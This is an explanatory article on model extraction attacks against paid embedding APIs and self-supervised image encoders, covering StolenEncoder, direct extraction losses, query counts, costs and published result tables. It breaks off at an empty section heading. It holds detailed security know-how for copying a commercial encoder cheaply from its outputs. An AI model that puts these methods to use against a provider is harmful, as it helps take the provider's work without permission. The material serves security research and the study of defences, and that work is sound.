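# Extraction attacks on embedding APIs and self-supervised encoders

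## What is an embedding service, and what would it mean to steal one?

An encoder is a machine-learning model that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into a fixed-length list of numbers called an embedding. Similar inputs get nearby embeddings, so a program can compare the content of two texts or two pictures by checking how close their embeddings are. Search tools use this to find documents that answer a question even when the wording differs, and shops use it to recommend products. Several companies sell access to encoders over the internet. The customer sends an input, the company's servers return the embedding, and the encoder stays with the company. *StolenEncoder* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2022) calls this arrangement encoder as a service (EaaS).

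Every answer such a company sells is also a training example, because it shows what the encoder returns for one input. Someone who collects enough of these examples can train their own model to return nearly the same numbers. Security researchers call this model extraction or model stealing. They call the encoder behind the service the victim encoder and the attacker's copy the surrogate encoder. Each input the attacker sends is a query.

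"Stealing" is a loose word for gaining, without paying for it, the ability to reproduce the encoder's behavior on inputs the attacker never sent. The attacker doesn't break into a server, and pays for each embedding like any other customer. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Vector embeddings*, customers even own the embeddings they receive.

### Three sentences as numbers

Suppose an encoder returns only three numbers per sentence:

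- "The cat slept on the sofa": (2, 2, 1)
- "A kitten is napping on the couch": (1, 2, 2)
- "The central bank raised interest rates": (1, −2, 2)

The usual way to compare two embeddings is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It equals the sum of the products of their matching numbers, divided by the product of their lengths. Each embedding above has length √9 = 3, so the divisor is always 9. For the cat and the kitten the sum is 2×1 + 2×2 + 1×2 = 8, so the similarity is 8/9, or about 0.89. For the cat and the bank the sum is 2 − 4 + 2 = 0, so the similarity is 0. For the kitten and the bank the similarity is 1/9, or about 0.11. The two animal sentences are by far the closest pair, even though they share only the words "on" and "the".

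A search tool embeds every document once and stores the embeddings. It then embeds each question and returns the documents whose embeddings have the highest cosine similarity to the question's. For classification, a customer collects embeddings of labeled examples and trains a small classifier on them. Researchers call the customer's job, such as search or classification, the downstream task.

### How an encoder learns without labels

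Self-supervised learning (SSL) takes its training signal from the data itself, whereas supervised learning needs people to label each example ("cat", "truck"). SSL can therefore train on very large unlabeled collections. A standard method for images is SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*. From each image in a batch of N, SimCLR makes two altered versions, or views, by random cropping, color distortion and blurring. The encoder turns all 2N views into embeddings, and a small network called the projection head maps each embedding to a shorter vector z. Training makes the two vectors from the same image more similar to each other and less similar to all the other vectors in the batch.

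The formula that does this is a contrastive loss. Chen and colleagues use the name NT-Xent; most of the work on extraction calls it InfoNCE. For two views i and j of one image it reads:

$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

Here sim is cosine similarity, the sum runs over every other view in the batch, and τ (the "temperature") sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. The fraction is close to 1 when view i is much more similar to its partner than to anything else, so the loss is close to 0. In the toy example, if the cat and kitten sentences are the matching pair, the bank sentence is the only other view, and τ = 0.5, then the numerator is exp(0.89/0.5), about 5.9. The denominator adds exp(0) = 1 for the bank sentence, so the fraction is 0.86 and the loss is 0.16. If the encoder had instead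 given the cat sentence a similarity of 0.89 to the bank sentence and 0 to the kitten sentence, the loss would be 1.93, and training would adjust the encoder's weights to reduce it.

The choice of alterations affects what the encoder learns. Two crops of one photograph tend to have the same mix of colors, so an encoder could match them by color alone and learn little else. Chen and colleagues found that color distortion prevents this. After training, they discard the projection head and keep the encoder.

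CLIP applies the same idea to images and text. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million image–caption pairs, raising the cosine similarity of each true pair in a batch and lowering that of every false one. This places images and text in a shared space, so a user can classify an image by embedding it along with several descriptions and choosing the nearest description.

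This kind of training is expensive because it needs many comparisons. Radford and colleagues went through their 400 million pairs 32 times in batches of 32,768. Their largest ResNet (a common type of image network) took 18 days on 592 V100 graphics processors, which is more than 10,000 processor-days, and their largest Vision Transformer took 12 days on 256. For text, *On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction* (Dziedzic, Dhawan and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate of over $1 million for training a large BERT model. Smaller encoders cost far less to train, but stealing them is still much cheaper. Dziedzic and Papernot's blog post *On stealing and defending self-supervised models* cites an estimate of at least $5,713.92 to train one mid-sized image encoder and about $72.49 to steal it. Answering a query takes only one pass of the input through the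 trained network, so providers charge little for it.

### What a customer sends, receives and pays

To use an embedding service, a customer names a model and supplies an input. In the example on OpenAI's reference page, *Create embeddings*, the input is "Hello world" and the reply contains the numbers 0.267, 0.535 and 0.802. These are evidently placeholders, since they are (1, 2, 3) scaled to length 1, but a real reply is also a plain list of decimals, given to many digits. OpenAI scales all its embeddings to length 1, so the cosine similarity of two embeddings can be computed with only multiplication and addition.

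Real embeddings are much longer. OpenAI launched its two current models in January 2024 (*New embedding models and API updates*), and they return 1,536 and 3,072 numbers by default. Google's newest encoder places text, images, audio, video and documents in one space. Its default length is 3,072, and it became generally available in April 2026, according to Google's documentation page *Gemini Embedding 2*. Cohere's Embed Multimodal v4 lets customers choose 256, 512, 1,024 or 1,536 numbers for text, images or a mixture, according to *Announcing Embed Multimodal v4*. OpenAI and Google customers can also request shorter embeddings, which take less storage but are somewhat lower in quality.

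Providers charge by the token, which is a word or a piece of one. The prices below are the standard 2026 rates from Google's price list and from OpenAI's page for *text-embedding-3-large*, the larger of its two models. The last column applies these rates to a million sentences of 30 tokens each.

| Model | Numbers per embedding (default) | Price per million text tokens | A million short sentences |
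|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 1,536 | $0.02 | $0.60 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 3,072 | $0.13 | $3.90 |
| Google Gemini Embedding 2 | 3,072 | $0.20 | $6.00 |

Images cost more. Google charges $0.00012 each, or $120 for a million. Rate limits are not much of an obstacle either. OpenAI accepts up to 2,048 inputs per request, and its lowest paid tier allows a million tokens a minute on the larger model, enough to embed those million sentences in half an hour.

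### What the attacker can do, and what the attacker wants

A threat model is a statement of what an attacker knows, wants and can do. In Liu and colleagues' threat model, the attacker has only a customer's access. They can send inputs of their choosing and read the embeddings that come back, but they cannot access the weights, the numbers inside the encoder that training has set. Researchers call this black-box access.

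The attacker may also not know how the victim encoder was built and trained. If its architecture (the type and size of the network) is secret, the attacker picks a capable one and hopes it is expressive enough. The attacker also needs unlabeled inputs to send, and Liu and colleagues report similar success with three sources: part of the victim's own training data, new data of the same kind, and data of a different kind. The attacker doesn't need to know the victim's SSL method either, because their attack trains the surrogate to match embeddings and never repeats the original training.

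This is a fair description of a customer's position today. Google's page for Gemini Embedding 2 gives the output length, input limits and a knowledge cutoff of November 2025, but not the architecture or training data. In experiments, though, researchers commonly take an encoder they have trained or downloaded and attack it using only its outputs. Dziedzic and colleagues worked this way throughout, while Liu and colleagues also attacked a paid service from Clarifai. Using a stand-in makes it easy to compare the surrogate with the victim, but it leaves out anything a live provider might do in response.

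According to Liu and colleagues, the attacker wants a surrogate that does as well as the victim on downstream tasks, built with few queries because queries cost money. With a good surrogate, the attacker can open a rival service or stop paying for the original. Dziedzic and colleagues add that a copy can help the attacker prepare other attacks, such as crafting inputs that fool the victim or extracting private training data.

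Earlier research on model extraction dealt mostly with classifiers, which return a label or a few scores. An encoder returns hundreds or thousands of numbers per query, which gives the attacker far more to learn from.

### A useful copy and a faithful copy

A surrogate can be good in two senses that are easy to confuse. It is useful if its embeddings work well for search or classification, and faithful if it returns nearly the same embeddings as the victim for the same inputs.

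A surrogate can work as well as the victim and still be incompatible with the victim's embeddings. Suppose a surrogate of the toy encoder returns the victim's numbers with every sign reversed, so that the cat sentence becomes (−2, −2, −1). The similarity between any two of the surrogate's embeddings is the same as between the victim's, because the minus signs cancel, so a search tool built entirely on the surrogate would work as well as one built on the victim. But the similarity between the surrogate's embedding of the cat sentence and the victim's is −1, and anyone who used the surrogate to search a database of the victim's embeddings would get the worst matches first.

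A thief who wants to start a rival service needs only a useful copy. Faithfulness matters to a customer who has stored millions of the victim's embeddings and wants to change encoders without paying to embed everything again, and it probably helps in attacks on the victim itself. Most extraction methods aim for faithfulness and get usefulness along with it because, as Liu and colleagues explain, the attacker may not know the downstream tasks at the time of the theft but can train the copy to match the victim's embeddings. The copy can do well without matching them closely. In one test by Dziedzic and colleagues, a surrogate classified photographs of house numbers slightly better than its victim (67.3% against 65.1%), while an exact replica would have scored about the same as the victim.

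Embedding inversion is a different attack, one that breaches privacy by trying to reconstruct the original text from its embedding. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) used one attack set-up to recover 47.4% of short health-related instructions from embeddings by OpenAI's smaller model, counting only exact matches but ignoring capitals and spacing.

### How researchers score a copy

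The standard test for image encoders is linear evaluation. The researcher freezes the encoder, embeds a labeled dataset, trains a single linear layer to predict the labels from the embeddings, and measures its accuracy on test images. One linear layer can do little by itself, so high accuracy means that the embeddings already separate the classes. SimCLR's best encoder reached 76.5% this way on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, matching a ResNet-50 trained with labels. Linear evaluation measures usefulness but doesn't measure faithfulness. The sign-reversed surrogate would get exactly the victim's score, since the linear layer can reverse the signs of its weights to compensate. To measure faithfulness, a researcher has to compare the two encoders' embeddings directly, for instance by their average cosine similarity on inputs that the attacker never sent.

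The usual score for text search is nDCG@10 (normalized discounted cumulative gain over the first ten results). Each relevant document in the first ten earns 1/log₂(r + 1) points, where r is its rank. That gives 1 point for first place, 0.63 for second, 0.5 for third and 0.29 for tenth. The score is the total divided by the highest total possible for that question, multiplied by 100, so it ranges from 0 to 100. If a question has two relevant documents and the encoder ranks them first and third, the total is 1.5 out of a possible 1.63 and the score is 92. If it ranks them ninth and tenth, the score is 36. Some datasets also grade how relevant each document is, and documents with higher grades earn more points.

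Most scores for text encoders come from two benchmarks, BEIR and MTEB (the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark). BEIR tests an encoder without further training on search datasets from fields such as science, medicine and finance, and its main score is nDCG@10. MTEB includes search datasets from BEIR and adds classification, clustering and sentence similarity tasks. An overall MTEB score averages tasks with different scoring rules, so it is not a percentage of right answers. OpenAI reports MTEB scores of 62.3% for its smaller model and 64.6% for its larger one, which costs six and a half times as much per token.

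## Why does an embedding give away more than a label?

Experiments favor the attacker who gets embeddings, but the length of the output is a poor measure of how much a query leaks. Dziedzic and colleagues hypothesized that encoders are easier to copy than classifiers because their outputs are much longer, so each query leaks more. *Dataset Inference for Self-Supervised Models* (2022) treats this as an established difference between the two kinds of model.

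### Counting bits

A label chosen from 1,000 classes carries at most log₂ 1,000 bits, or about 10. A standard SimCLR encoder returns 2,048 numbers of 32 bits each, or 65,536 bits in total. By this count, an embedding has more than 6,500 times as many bits as a label.

That figure is only a ceiling, and real embeddings fall far below it. Many of the 32 bits go on digits too small to affect a comparison between two embeddings. The numbers also overlap. If one number in an embedding were always twice another, it would add nothing, and partial overlap of this kind is common. Suppose that the embeddings of real photographs vary along only 100 directions, with 8 meaningful bits along each. The embedding would then carry 800 bits, the equivalent of 80 labels. (These two figures are illustrations, not measurements.)

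Each embedding also reveals less about the encoder as the surrogate improves. Because the attacker already knows the input, a half-trained surrogate can predict much of the next embedding, and it learns only from the part it gets wrong. Similarly, a label that the attacker could have guessed adds almost no information.

### A model that three queries give away

A linear model shows what exact numbers are worth. Let the victim compute y = Wx, where x is a list of three numbers and W is a table of secret weights with one row per output. With two outputs, W might be:

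$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 & -2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The attacker sends x = (1, 0, 0) and gets back (2, 1), which is the first column of W. The inputs (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) return the other two columns, and the copy is exact. Any three inputs would work if none is a linear combination of the other two, because the attacker could then solve the resulting equations for W. If the model had 2,048 outputs, W would hold 6,144 unknown weights, but three queries would still be enough because each would supply 2,048 equations. In this example, a longer output therefore lets the attacker copy a much larger model with the same number of queries.

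Now suppose the service returns only a label, "positive" or "negative", for the first output. The input (1, 0, 0) gets "positive", so the first weight is above zero, but it could be 0.01 or 500. To learn more, the attacker has to find where the label flips. For inputs of the form (1, t, 0), the hidden output is 2 − t, which changes sign at t = 2. If the attacker tries t = 4 and gets "negative", the flip lies between 0 and 4. Twelve more queries, each halving the interval, locate it to within 0.001. A similar search along (1, 0, t) takes another 13. After 27 queries, the attacker knows to about three decimal places that the second weight is minus half the first and the third is half the first. The attacker can't learn the actual sizes, because the weights (4, −2, 2) would produce the same label for every input. The attacker also knows nothing about the second row of W.

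Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues measured this gap on small classifiers in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016). A logistic regression multiplies the input by its weights, adds a constant and squashes the result into a probability. Anyone who sees the probability can undo the squashing to get a linear equation, so an attacker needs d + 1 queries for an input of d numbers, one for each weight and one for the constant. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) gives the formal result for linear regression, where d + 1 queries recover the model with no error and certain success. Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average. With only labels, the comparable attack took about 2,050 queries, 50 times as many, although an approximate attack matched the victim on over 99% of inputs after 827. For neural networks with 20 hidden units, 5,410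 queries with probabilities gave copies that agreed with their victims more than 99.9% of the time, while 108,200 queries with labels gave 99.2% agreement.

It is less clear how far this applies to a deep encoder. *Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation* (2021) proves that a linear classifier trained on another's probabilities recovers the other's weights exactly once it has at least as many examples as the input has dimensions. With fewer, it learns only the part of the weights that lies in the span of its examples. In the toy model, an attacker who sent only (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) would have a copy that is right for every input ending in zero and unreliable for the rest. The choice of queries therefore matters even when every answer is exact. But this linear theory assumes that teacher and student share the same features, a limitation that *A Theoretical Analysis of Soft-Label vs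 Hard-Label Training in Neural Networks* (2024) calls significant. Someone copying a deep encoder has to learn the features too, and the theory gives no query count for that.

### The same victim, copied both ways

Dziedzic and colleagues tested their hypothesis. The victim was a SimCLR encoder with 512 outputs, which they had trained on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes. To get labels from the encoder, they added a final layer trained to sort images into the ten classes. They then trained one surrogate on the victim's embeddings and another on its labels, and scored both by linear evaluation on CIFAR10, STL10 (similar objects) and SVHN (house numbers). In the table, "fine-tuned" means that they replaced the label-trained surrogate's final layer with a new one for each test, as linear evaluation does for an encoder.

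| Encoder | CIFAR10 | STL10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | 79.0 | 67.9 | 65.1 |
| Copy from embeddings | 75.5 | 64.6 | 69.6 |
| Copy from labels, fine-tuned | 66.9 | 56.0 | 38.1 |
| Copy from labels, not fine-tuned | 65.6 | 52.4 | 32.1 |

The embedding copy leads by 8.6 points on both CIFAR10 and STL10, and by 31.5 on house numbers. Its scores are identical to those of an attack that used 9,000 queries, all images from CIFAR10's test set. Dziedzic and colleagues give no separate count for the label copy, which presumably saw the same images. If so, its 9,000 labels contained less than 4 kilobytes of information, while the embeddings took up 18 megabytes. The embedding copy then had about 5,000 times as much raw data but gained only 8.6 points on the task the labels were designed for, which suggests that counting bits greatly exaggerates the advantage of embeddings. Most of what the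 label copy can do must come from its training images and its architecture.

The comparison has several weaknesses:

- The victim is small, and this is one victim with one type of architecture, so the size of the gap may not hold for a commercial encoder.
- The labels come from a layer fitted to CIFAR10. They have only ten possible values, whereas a classifier with 1,000 classes would leak more per label, and they suit one of the three tests much better than SVHN.
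- The queries come from CIFAR10's own test set, which may flatter both copies in the CIFAR10 column.
- The two copies used different training objectives, and that choice alone can outweigh the advantage of embeddings. With a loss based on Wasserstein distance, a copy trained on embeddings from the same 9,000 queries scored 63.9, 50.8 and 49.5, which is worse than the fine-tuned label copy on CIFAR10 and STL10.

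In *Can't Steal?*, Sha, He and colleagues (2022) attacked encoders they had trained on CIFAR10 with four SSL methods, and embeddings also beat labels and class probabilities in every case. They measured agreement, which is how closely the predictions of a classifier built on the copy match those of one built on the victim. For the SimCLR victim, agreement was 0.785 from embeddings and 0.712 from labels when the queries were CIFAR10 images, and 0.507 from embeddings and 0.192 from labels when they were images of house numbers. These encoders are small too, so the study is stronger evidence for the direction of the gap than for its size.

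In one of their experiments, which used STL10 images as queries, a copy trained on the victim's class probabilities reached an accuracy of 0.359, and one trained on its embeddings reached 0.500. Exactness can't explain this difference, because class probabilities are exact numbers too, like the outputs in the linear example. The number of outputs does matter, because a classifier's scores leave out most of what the encoder has computed.

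### Why the copy works on tasks the attacker never queried

The final layer in Dziedzic and colleagues' experiment combines an embedding's 512 numbers into ten class scores, so the embedding can move in at least 502 independent directions without changing any score. An attacker who sees only labels or probabilities can't see what the encoder has stored along those directions, and some of it may be needed for another task.

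The toy encoder embedded the cat sentence as (2, 2, 1), the kitten sentence as (1, 2, 2) and the central bank sentence as (1, −2, 2). A classifier that separates animals from finance needs only the second number, which is positive for the two animals and negative for the bank. An attacker who sees only its labels could train a surrogate that returns (0, 1, 0) for both animals and still gets every label right. If a later customer wants to tell adult animals from young ones, the victim's embeddings can help, because the cat's first number is larger than its third and the kitten's is smaller. The surrogate's embeddings can't, because its training never rewarded it for keeping the two animals apart. A surrogate trained to reproduce the victim's embeddings would have kept the difference, even if the attacker had never considered the animals' ages.

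This explains why the gap between the two copies is so wide on house numbers, a task for which the CIFAR10 labels are nearly useless. It also explains how an attacker can learn about one kind of picture by sending another. Dziedzic and colleagues attacked the CIFAR10 victim using only images of house numbers. The copy scored 35.7% on CIFAR10 after 500 queries, 50.5% after 5,000 and 71.8% after 50,000, compared with the victim's 79.0%. It had never received an embedding of an animal or a vehicle. Both kinds of picture contain shapes, edges and textures, and the embeddings of house numbers apparently depended on enough of the victim's features for the attacker to copy many of them.

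Poorly chosen queries still produce a worse copy. A copy trained on embeddings of 9,000 CIFAR10 images reached 75.5% accuracy on CIFAR10, higher than one trained on 50,000 pictures of house numbers. On STL10, the house-number copy reached only 57.6%, ten points below the victim. An embedding carries information about many tasks, but only to the extent that the input activates the relevant features.

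### How much of an embedding is particular to its encoder?

Some of the information in an embedding may be common to all good encoders. If so, an attacker could get that part from a free model and would need the victim model only for the rest. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that increasingly capable models converge on the same representation of the world, whatever their architecture or training data.

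Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, trained a translator between the embedding spaces of two text encoders without any text that both had embedded. The translator learned from a million embeddings per encoder, each set made from different texts. It was trained to make translated embeddings look like the target encoder's own while preserving the similarities between them. This can work only if the two sets of embeddings have much the same shape. Across 20 encoder pairings, the correct target was the nearest of 8,192 candidates to the translated embedding 82% to 100% of the time.

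Two results weaken the case. Three of the five encoders began from the same pretrained network, BERT, and among those three the correct match was nearly always the closest even without translation. Their similarity is therefore weak evidence that unrelated encoders converge, although the translator also worked between encoders with different starting points. The method also did much worse on medical records, a kind of text it had not trained on. In the worst pairing it found the right match 1% of the time, even though the average cosine similarity to the target was still 0.82. Some encoders place all their embeddings close together, so average cosine similarity can be high even when matching is nearly useless, and it is not enough on its own to show that a stolen copy is faithful.

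Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that common measures of similarity overstate convergence. Longer embeddings raise some scores even between unrelated models, and searching many layers for the best match will turn up a good one by chance. To correct for this, they shuffled which embedding belonged to which input, recomputed the scores and counted only similarity above that chance level. The apparent convergence in overall geometry largely disappeared. Models still agreed on which inputs are neighbors, though not on how far apart they are. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, accept the correction but find that agreement extends beyond neighborhoods. They connected all the inputs into one network using the shortest possible set of links, and better models shared more of the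 same links. Agreement weakened as they required the lengths of the links to match. Both studies compare image models with language models, a harder case than two text encoders, and *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) treats the conflict between similarity measures as unresolved.

*When the Bill Falls* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) in effect tested whether an attacker could use a small map to turn a free encoder's embeddings into the victim's. The study was about how companies switch encoders, but the new encoder can stand for the attacker's free one and the old encoder for the victim. Using 10,000 documents embedded by both, Zhao and colleagues fitted a rotation from the new space to the old one, then used rotated query embeddings to search documents stored in the old space. The rotated queries kept between 6% and 98% of the new encoder's recall (the share of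 relevant documents among the first ten results), with a median of 60%. More flexible maps helped some pairs, but a small neural network did little better than a linear map. Published results for *Drift-Adapter* (2025), a method that trains such maps, are much higher, at 95–99%. Zhao and colleagues reached that range mainly when the two encoders were close relatives, such as the small and large versions of one Qwen model.

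At the prices quoted earlier, embedding 10,000 short sentences with OpenAI's larger model costs about four cents, so the shortcut would be almost free if it worked. It usually doesn't work well, which means the victim's embeddings contain a lot of information that a free encoder's embeddings lack. An attacker who wants a faithful copy has to pay for more queries to get that information.

A surrogate can be useful without closely matching the victim's embeddings. Dziedzic and colleagues measured the average distance between the victim's embeddings and those of several other encoders. An encoder trained separately from a different random start was 34.1 away. The surrogate trained with the InfoNCE loss and 9,000 queries was even farther, at 44, yet a surrogate trained the same way scored within four points of the victim on CIFAR10. Raw distance exaggerates the mismatch, because a loss built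 on cosine similarity doesn't constrain the lengths of the embeddings. Even so, the surrogate had evidently learned which images belong together without learning where the victim places them in embedding space.

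## How is a copy of a vision encoder trained from its outputs?

An attacker embeds a set of images with the victim encoder, shows the same images to a surrogate, and adjusts the surrogate until its embeddings resemble the victim's. Dziedzic and colleagues call this direct extraction, and nearly every published attack on vision encoders is a variation on it. The loop has four steps:

1. Choose images. The attacker collects unlabeled pictures and sets up a surrogate with random weights, whose last layer returns as many numbers as the API does.
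2. Query. The attacker sends a batch of images to the API and stores the embeddings.
3. Compare. The surrogate embeds the same images, and a formula called the loss turns the mismatch between the two sets of embeddings into one number.
4. Update. The training program works out, for every weight in the surrogate, which direction of change would reduce the loss, and moves the weight a small step that way. In symbols, θ ← θ − η∇L, where θ stands for the weights, L for the loss and η for the step size.

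The program then moves on to the next batch. One pass through all the images is an epoch, and the attacks below typically run for about 100 epochs. If the attacker reuses the stored embeddings, only the first epoch needs queries. But training works better when the surrogate sees each image in many altered versions (cropped, flipped, recolored), and to get embeddings for every new version, the attacker has to query the victim again in every epoch.

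### What counts as a close match

The simplest loss is mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared differences between matching numbers in the surrogate's and the target's embeddings. Suppose the toy encoder from the first section embeds pictures instead of sentences and places a cat at (2, 2, 1). If a half-trained surrogate returns (2, 1, 2) for the cat, the differences are 0, −1 and 1, and the MSE is 2/3. The update raises the second number and lowers the third. MSE also penalizes embeddings of the wrong length. An output of (4, 4, 2) would point in the right direction, with a cosine similarity of 1, but its MSE would be 3.

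MSE compares embeddings one image at a time, so it doesn't measure whether the surrogate's embedding of an image is closer to the victim's embedding of that image than to its embeddings of others. The first surrogate's cat embedding, (2, 1, 2), has a cosine similarity of 8/9 to both the victim's cat embedding and its kitten embedding, so it doesn't distinguish the two. InfoNCE, the contrastive loss used to train SimCLR, penalizes this when the attacker applies it across the two encoders. The surrogate's and victim's cat embeddings form the matching pair, and the victim's embeddings of other images serve as the non-matching examples. With a temperature of 0.5, the loss is 0.88 for (2, 1, 2) and 0.66 for a perfect copy of the victim's cat embedding.

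But the perfect copy doesn't have the lowest loss. The embedding (2, 1, 0) has a loss of 0.54, because it is slightly less similar to the victim's cat than the perfect copy is but much farther from the kitten. Training with a contrastive loss therefore pushes a surrogate to separate images, even where that makes its embeddings differ from the victim's. This helps explain how the InfoNCE surrogate in the previous section could be useful without being faithful.

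The Soft Nearest Neighbor loss, which Frosst and colleagues described in 2019, is also contrastive. In its original form it measures closeness by squared distance, where InfoNCE uses cosine similarity. With a for the surrogate's embedding of image i, v for the victim's, and the sum running over every other embedding z in the batch, it reads:

$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{\exp(-\lVert a_i - v_i \rVert^2/\tau)}{\sum_{z \neq a_i} \exp(-\lVert a_i - z \rVert^2/\tau)}$$

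This form of the loss depends on the embedding's length, as MSE does, and on the other images, as InfoNCE does.

### Copying the embedding or the discarded projection head

SimCLR discards its projection head after training, so the API never returns the vectors that the training loss compared. Dziedzic and colleagues tested whether an attacker would do better by rebuilding the head. The attacker sends two altered versions of each image and trains a small network to map the two returned embeddings to nearly the same vector, then trains the surrogate on this network's outputs. Dziedzic and colleagues also tested a best case for the attacker, in which the victim's real head was available.

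The victim was the CIFAR10 encoder from the previous section, and each attack used 9,000 queries. The table gives linear evaluation accuracy in percent.

| Attack | Loss | CIFAR10 | STL10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the victim) | | 79.0 | 67.9 | 65.1 |
| Direct extraction | Soft Nearest Neighbor | 76.9 | 67.1 | 67.3 |
| Direct extraction | MSE | 75.5 | 64.8 | 58.8 |
| Direct extraction | InfoNCE | 75.5 | 64.6 | 69.6 |
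| With a rebuilt head | SimSiam method for the head | 59.9 | 52.8 | 56.3 |
| With the victim's real head | InfoNCE | 75.6 | 65.0 | 69.8 |

The two InfoNCE rows are the fairest comparison because they differ only in the head. Their scores are within half a point of each other on every task, so even the real head made almost no difference. The rebuilt head did much worse here, although Dziedzic and colleagues report that rebuilding helped with some losses, including InfoNCE, and hurt with MSE. Rebuilding the head also requires some knowledge of how the provider trained the encoder, and it uses paired queries, which are easier to notice.

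The choice of loss mattered more. A loss from Barlow Twins, another SSL method, produced a copy that scored 26.9% on CIFAR10. The ranking of the losses also changed with the victim encoder. When the victim was trained on house numbers, InfoNCE beat Soft Nearest Neighbor on all three tasks, scoring 56.3% against 48.4% on CIFAR10.

A larger victim encoder was harder to copy. Dziedzic and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million images, querying it with images from the same set. They tested the copies on CIFAR100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and Fashion-MNIST (grayscale images of clothing).

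| Queries | Loss | CIFAR10 | CIFAR100 | STL10 | SVHN | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the victim) | | 90.3 | 71.5 | 94.9 | 79.4 | 91.9 |
| 50,000 | MSE | 51.0 | 17.2 | 49.5 | 39.7 | 84.7 |
| 50,000 | InfoNCE | 65.2 | 35.1 | 64.9 | 62.1 | 88.5 |
| 200,000 | MSE | 56.1 | 22.6 | 47.8 | 55.4 | 87.6 |
| 200,000 | InfoNCE | 79.0 | 53.4 | 81.2 | 48.3 | 90.5 |
| 250,000 | InfoNCE | 80.0 | 57.0 | 85.8 | 71.5 | 90.2 |

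At Google's current image price, 250,000 queries would cost $30. That many queries produced a copy within two points of the victim on clothing but more than 14 points behind on CIFAR100, where the classifier has to separate 100 kinds of object. The InfoNCE score on SVHN fell from 62.1% to 48.3% as queries rose from 50,000 to 200,000 and then jumped to 71.5%, which looks more like noise between runs than an effect of the number of queries.

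Dziedzic and colleagues conclude that MSE tends to be the better loss when queries are limited and InfoNCE when there are more. Their evidence for MSE comes from a small CIFAR10 victim encoder, which they queried with pictures of house numbers. On the CIFAR10 task, MSE led at 1,000 queries (43.4% against 38.6%) and at 5,000 (55.6% against 50.5%). The two losses tied at 10,000, and InfoNCE led by ten points at 50,000, so "limited" here means fewer than about 10,000 queries. The ImageNet results don't show an advantage for MSE, since InfoNCE led on all five tasks at 50,000 queries, by between 4 and 22 points.

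MSE did outperform InfoNCE on CIFAR10 in one test against the ImageNet victim, where the 50,000 queries were CIFAR10 images. The MSE copy scored 75.7% on CIFAR10, against 61.8% for the InfoNCE copy, but only 27.3% on STL10, against 56.8%. It had apparently learned to reproduce the victim's outputs for images like the queries, but not for many others.

### One answer for many versions of an image

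Liu and colleagues designed StolenEncoder for an attacker with few images and a small budget. Its first loss term is plain matching on the images the attacker sent:

$$\mathcal{L}_1 = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} d\big(v(x), s(x)\big)$$

The surrogate is trained to minimize the distance d between its embedding s(x) and the victim's embedding v(x) for each image x in the attacker's set D. By default, d is Euclidean distance. With a few thousand images this isn't enough, because the surrogate can memorize the victim's embeddings of those images without learning how the victim would embed others. Altered versions of the images would give it more to learn from. If A(x) is a randomly altered version of x, the obvious second term compares v(A(x)) with s(A(x)). But the attacker draws a new version of each image in every epoch and has to query the victim for each one, so training for e epochs takes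 (e + 1) × |D| queries.

StolenEncoder avoids this by relying on how the victim learned. Contrastive training pushes an encoder to return similar embeddings for two versions of one image, so v(A(x)) should be close to v(x), which the attacker has already paid for. The second term becomes:

$$\mathcal{L}_2 = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} d\big(v(x), s(A(x))\big)$$

Given a mirrored or gray version of a photograph, the surrogate is trained to return the victim's output for the original. The full loss is L₁ + λL₂, with λ = 20 by default. The attack uses one query per image, however long training runs.

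Liu and colleagues tested this on SimCLR encoders they had trained themselves. In the main comparison, they trained the victim on CIFAR10 and gave the attacker 2,500 ImageNet images. The downstream task was to classify photographs of German traffic signs from the GTSRB dataset into 43 classes.

| How the encoder was made | Queries | Accuracy on traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | | 80.67% |
| Plain matching only (L₁) | 2,500 | 51.50% |
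| A new query for every altered version | 252,500 | 79.11% |
| StolenEncoder | 2,500 | 79.17% |
| SimCLR on the attacker's own 2,500 images | 0 | 71.40% |

Reusing the answers cut the number of queries by a factor of 101 without lowering accuracy. The result was similar with 1,500 images, where accuracy was 77.73% with 1,500 queries and 76.71% with 151,500.

The last row shows that an attacker could get most of the copy's accuracy on this task without the API. Running SimCLR on the same 2,500 pictures produced an encoder with 89% of the victim's accuracy, far more than plain matching achieved. StolenEncoder reached 98%, and using the API added about eight points.

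Liu and colleagues repeated the attack on victims trained on STL10 and on Food101, a set of food photographs, and tested every copy on four tasks. Each copy kept at least 98% of its victim's accuracy. The copies were much better than their victims at recognizing house numbers, where the copy of the CIFAR10 victim reached 77.0% accuracy and the victim reached 59.6%. Liu and colleagues suspect that ImageNet photographs resemble house numbers more than the victims' own training images do. Training a copy of the CIFAR10 encoder took 0.12 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 12.5 hours for the victim.

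### Using the other images as reference points

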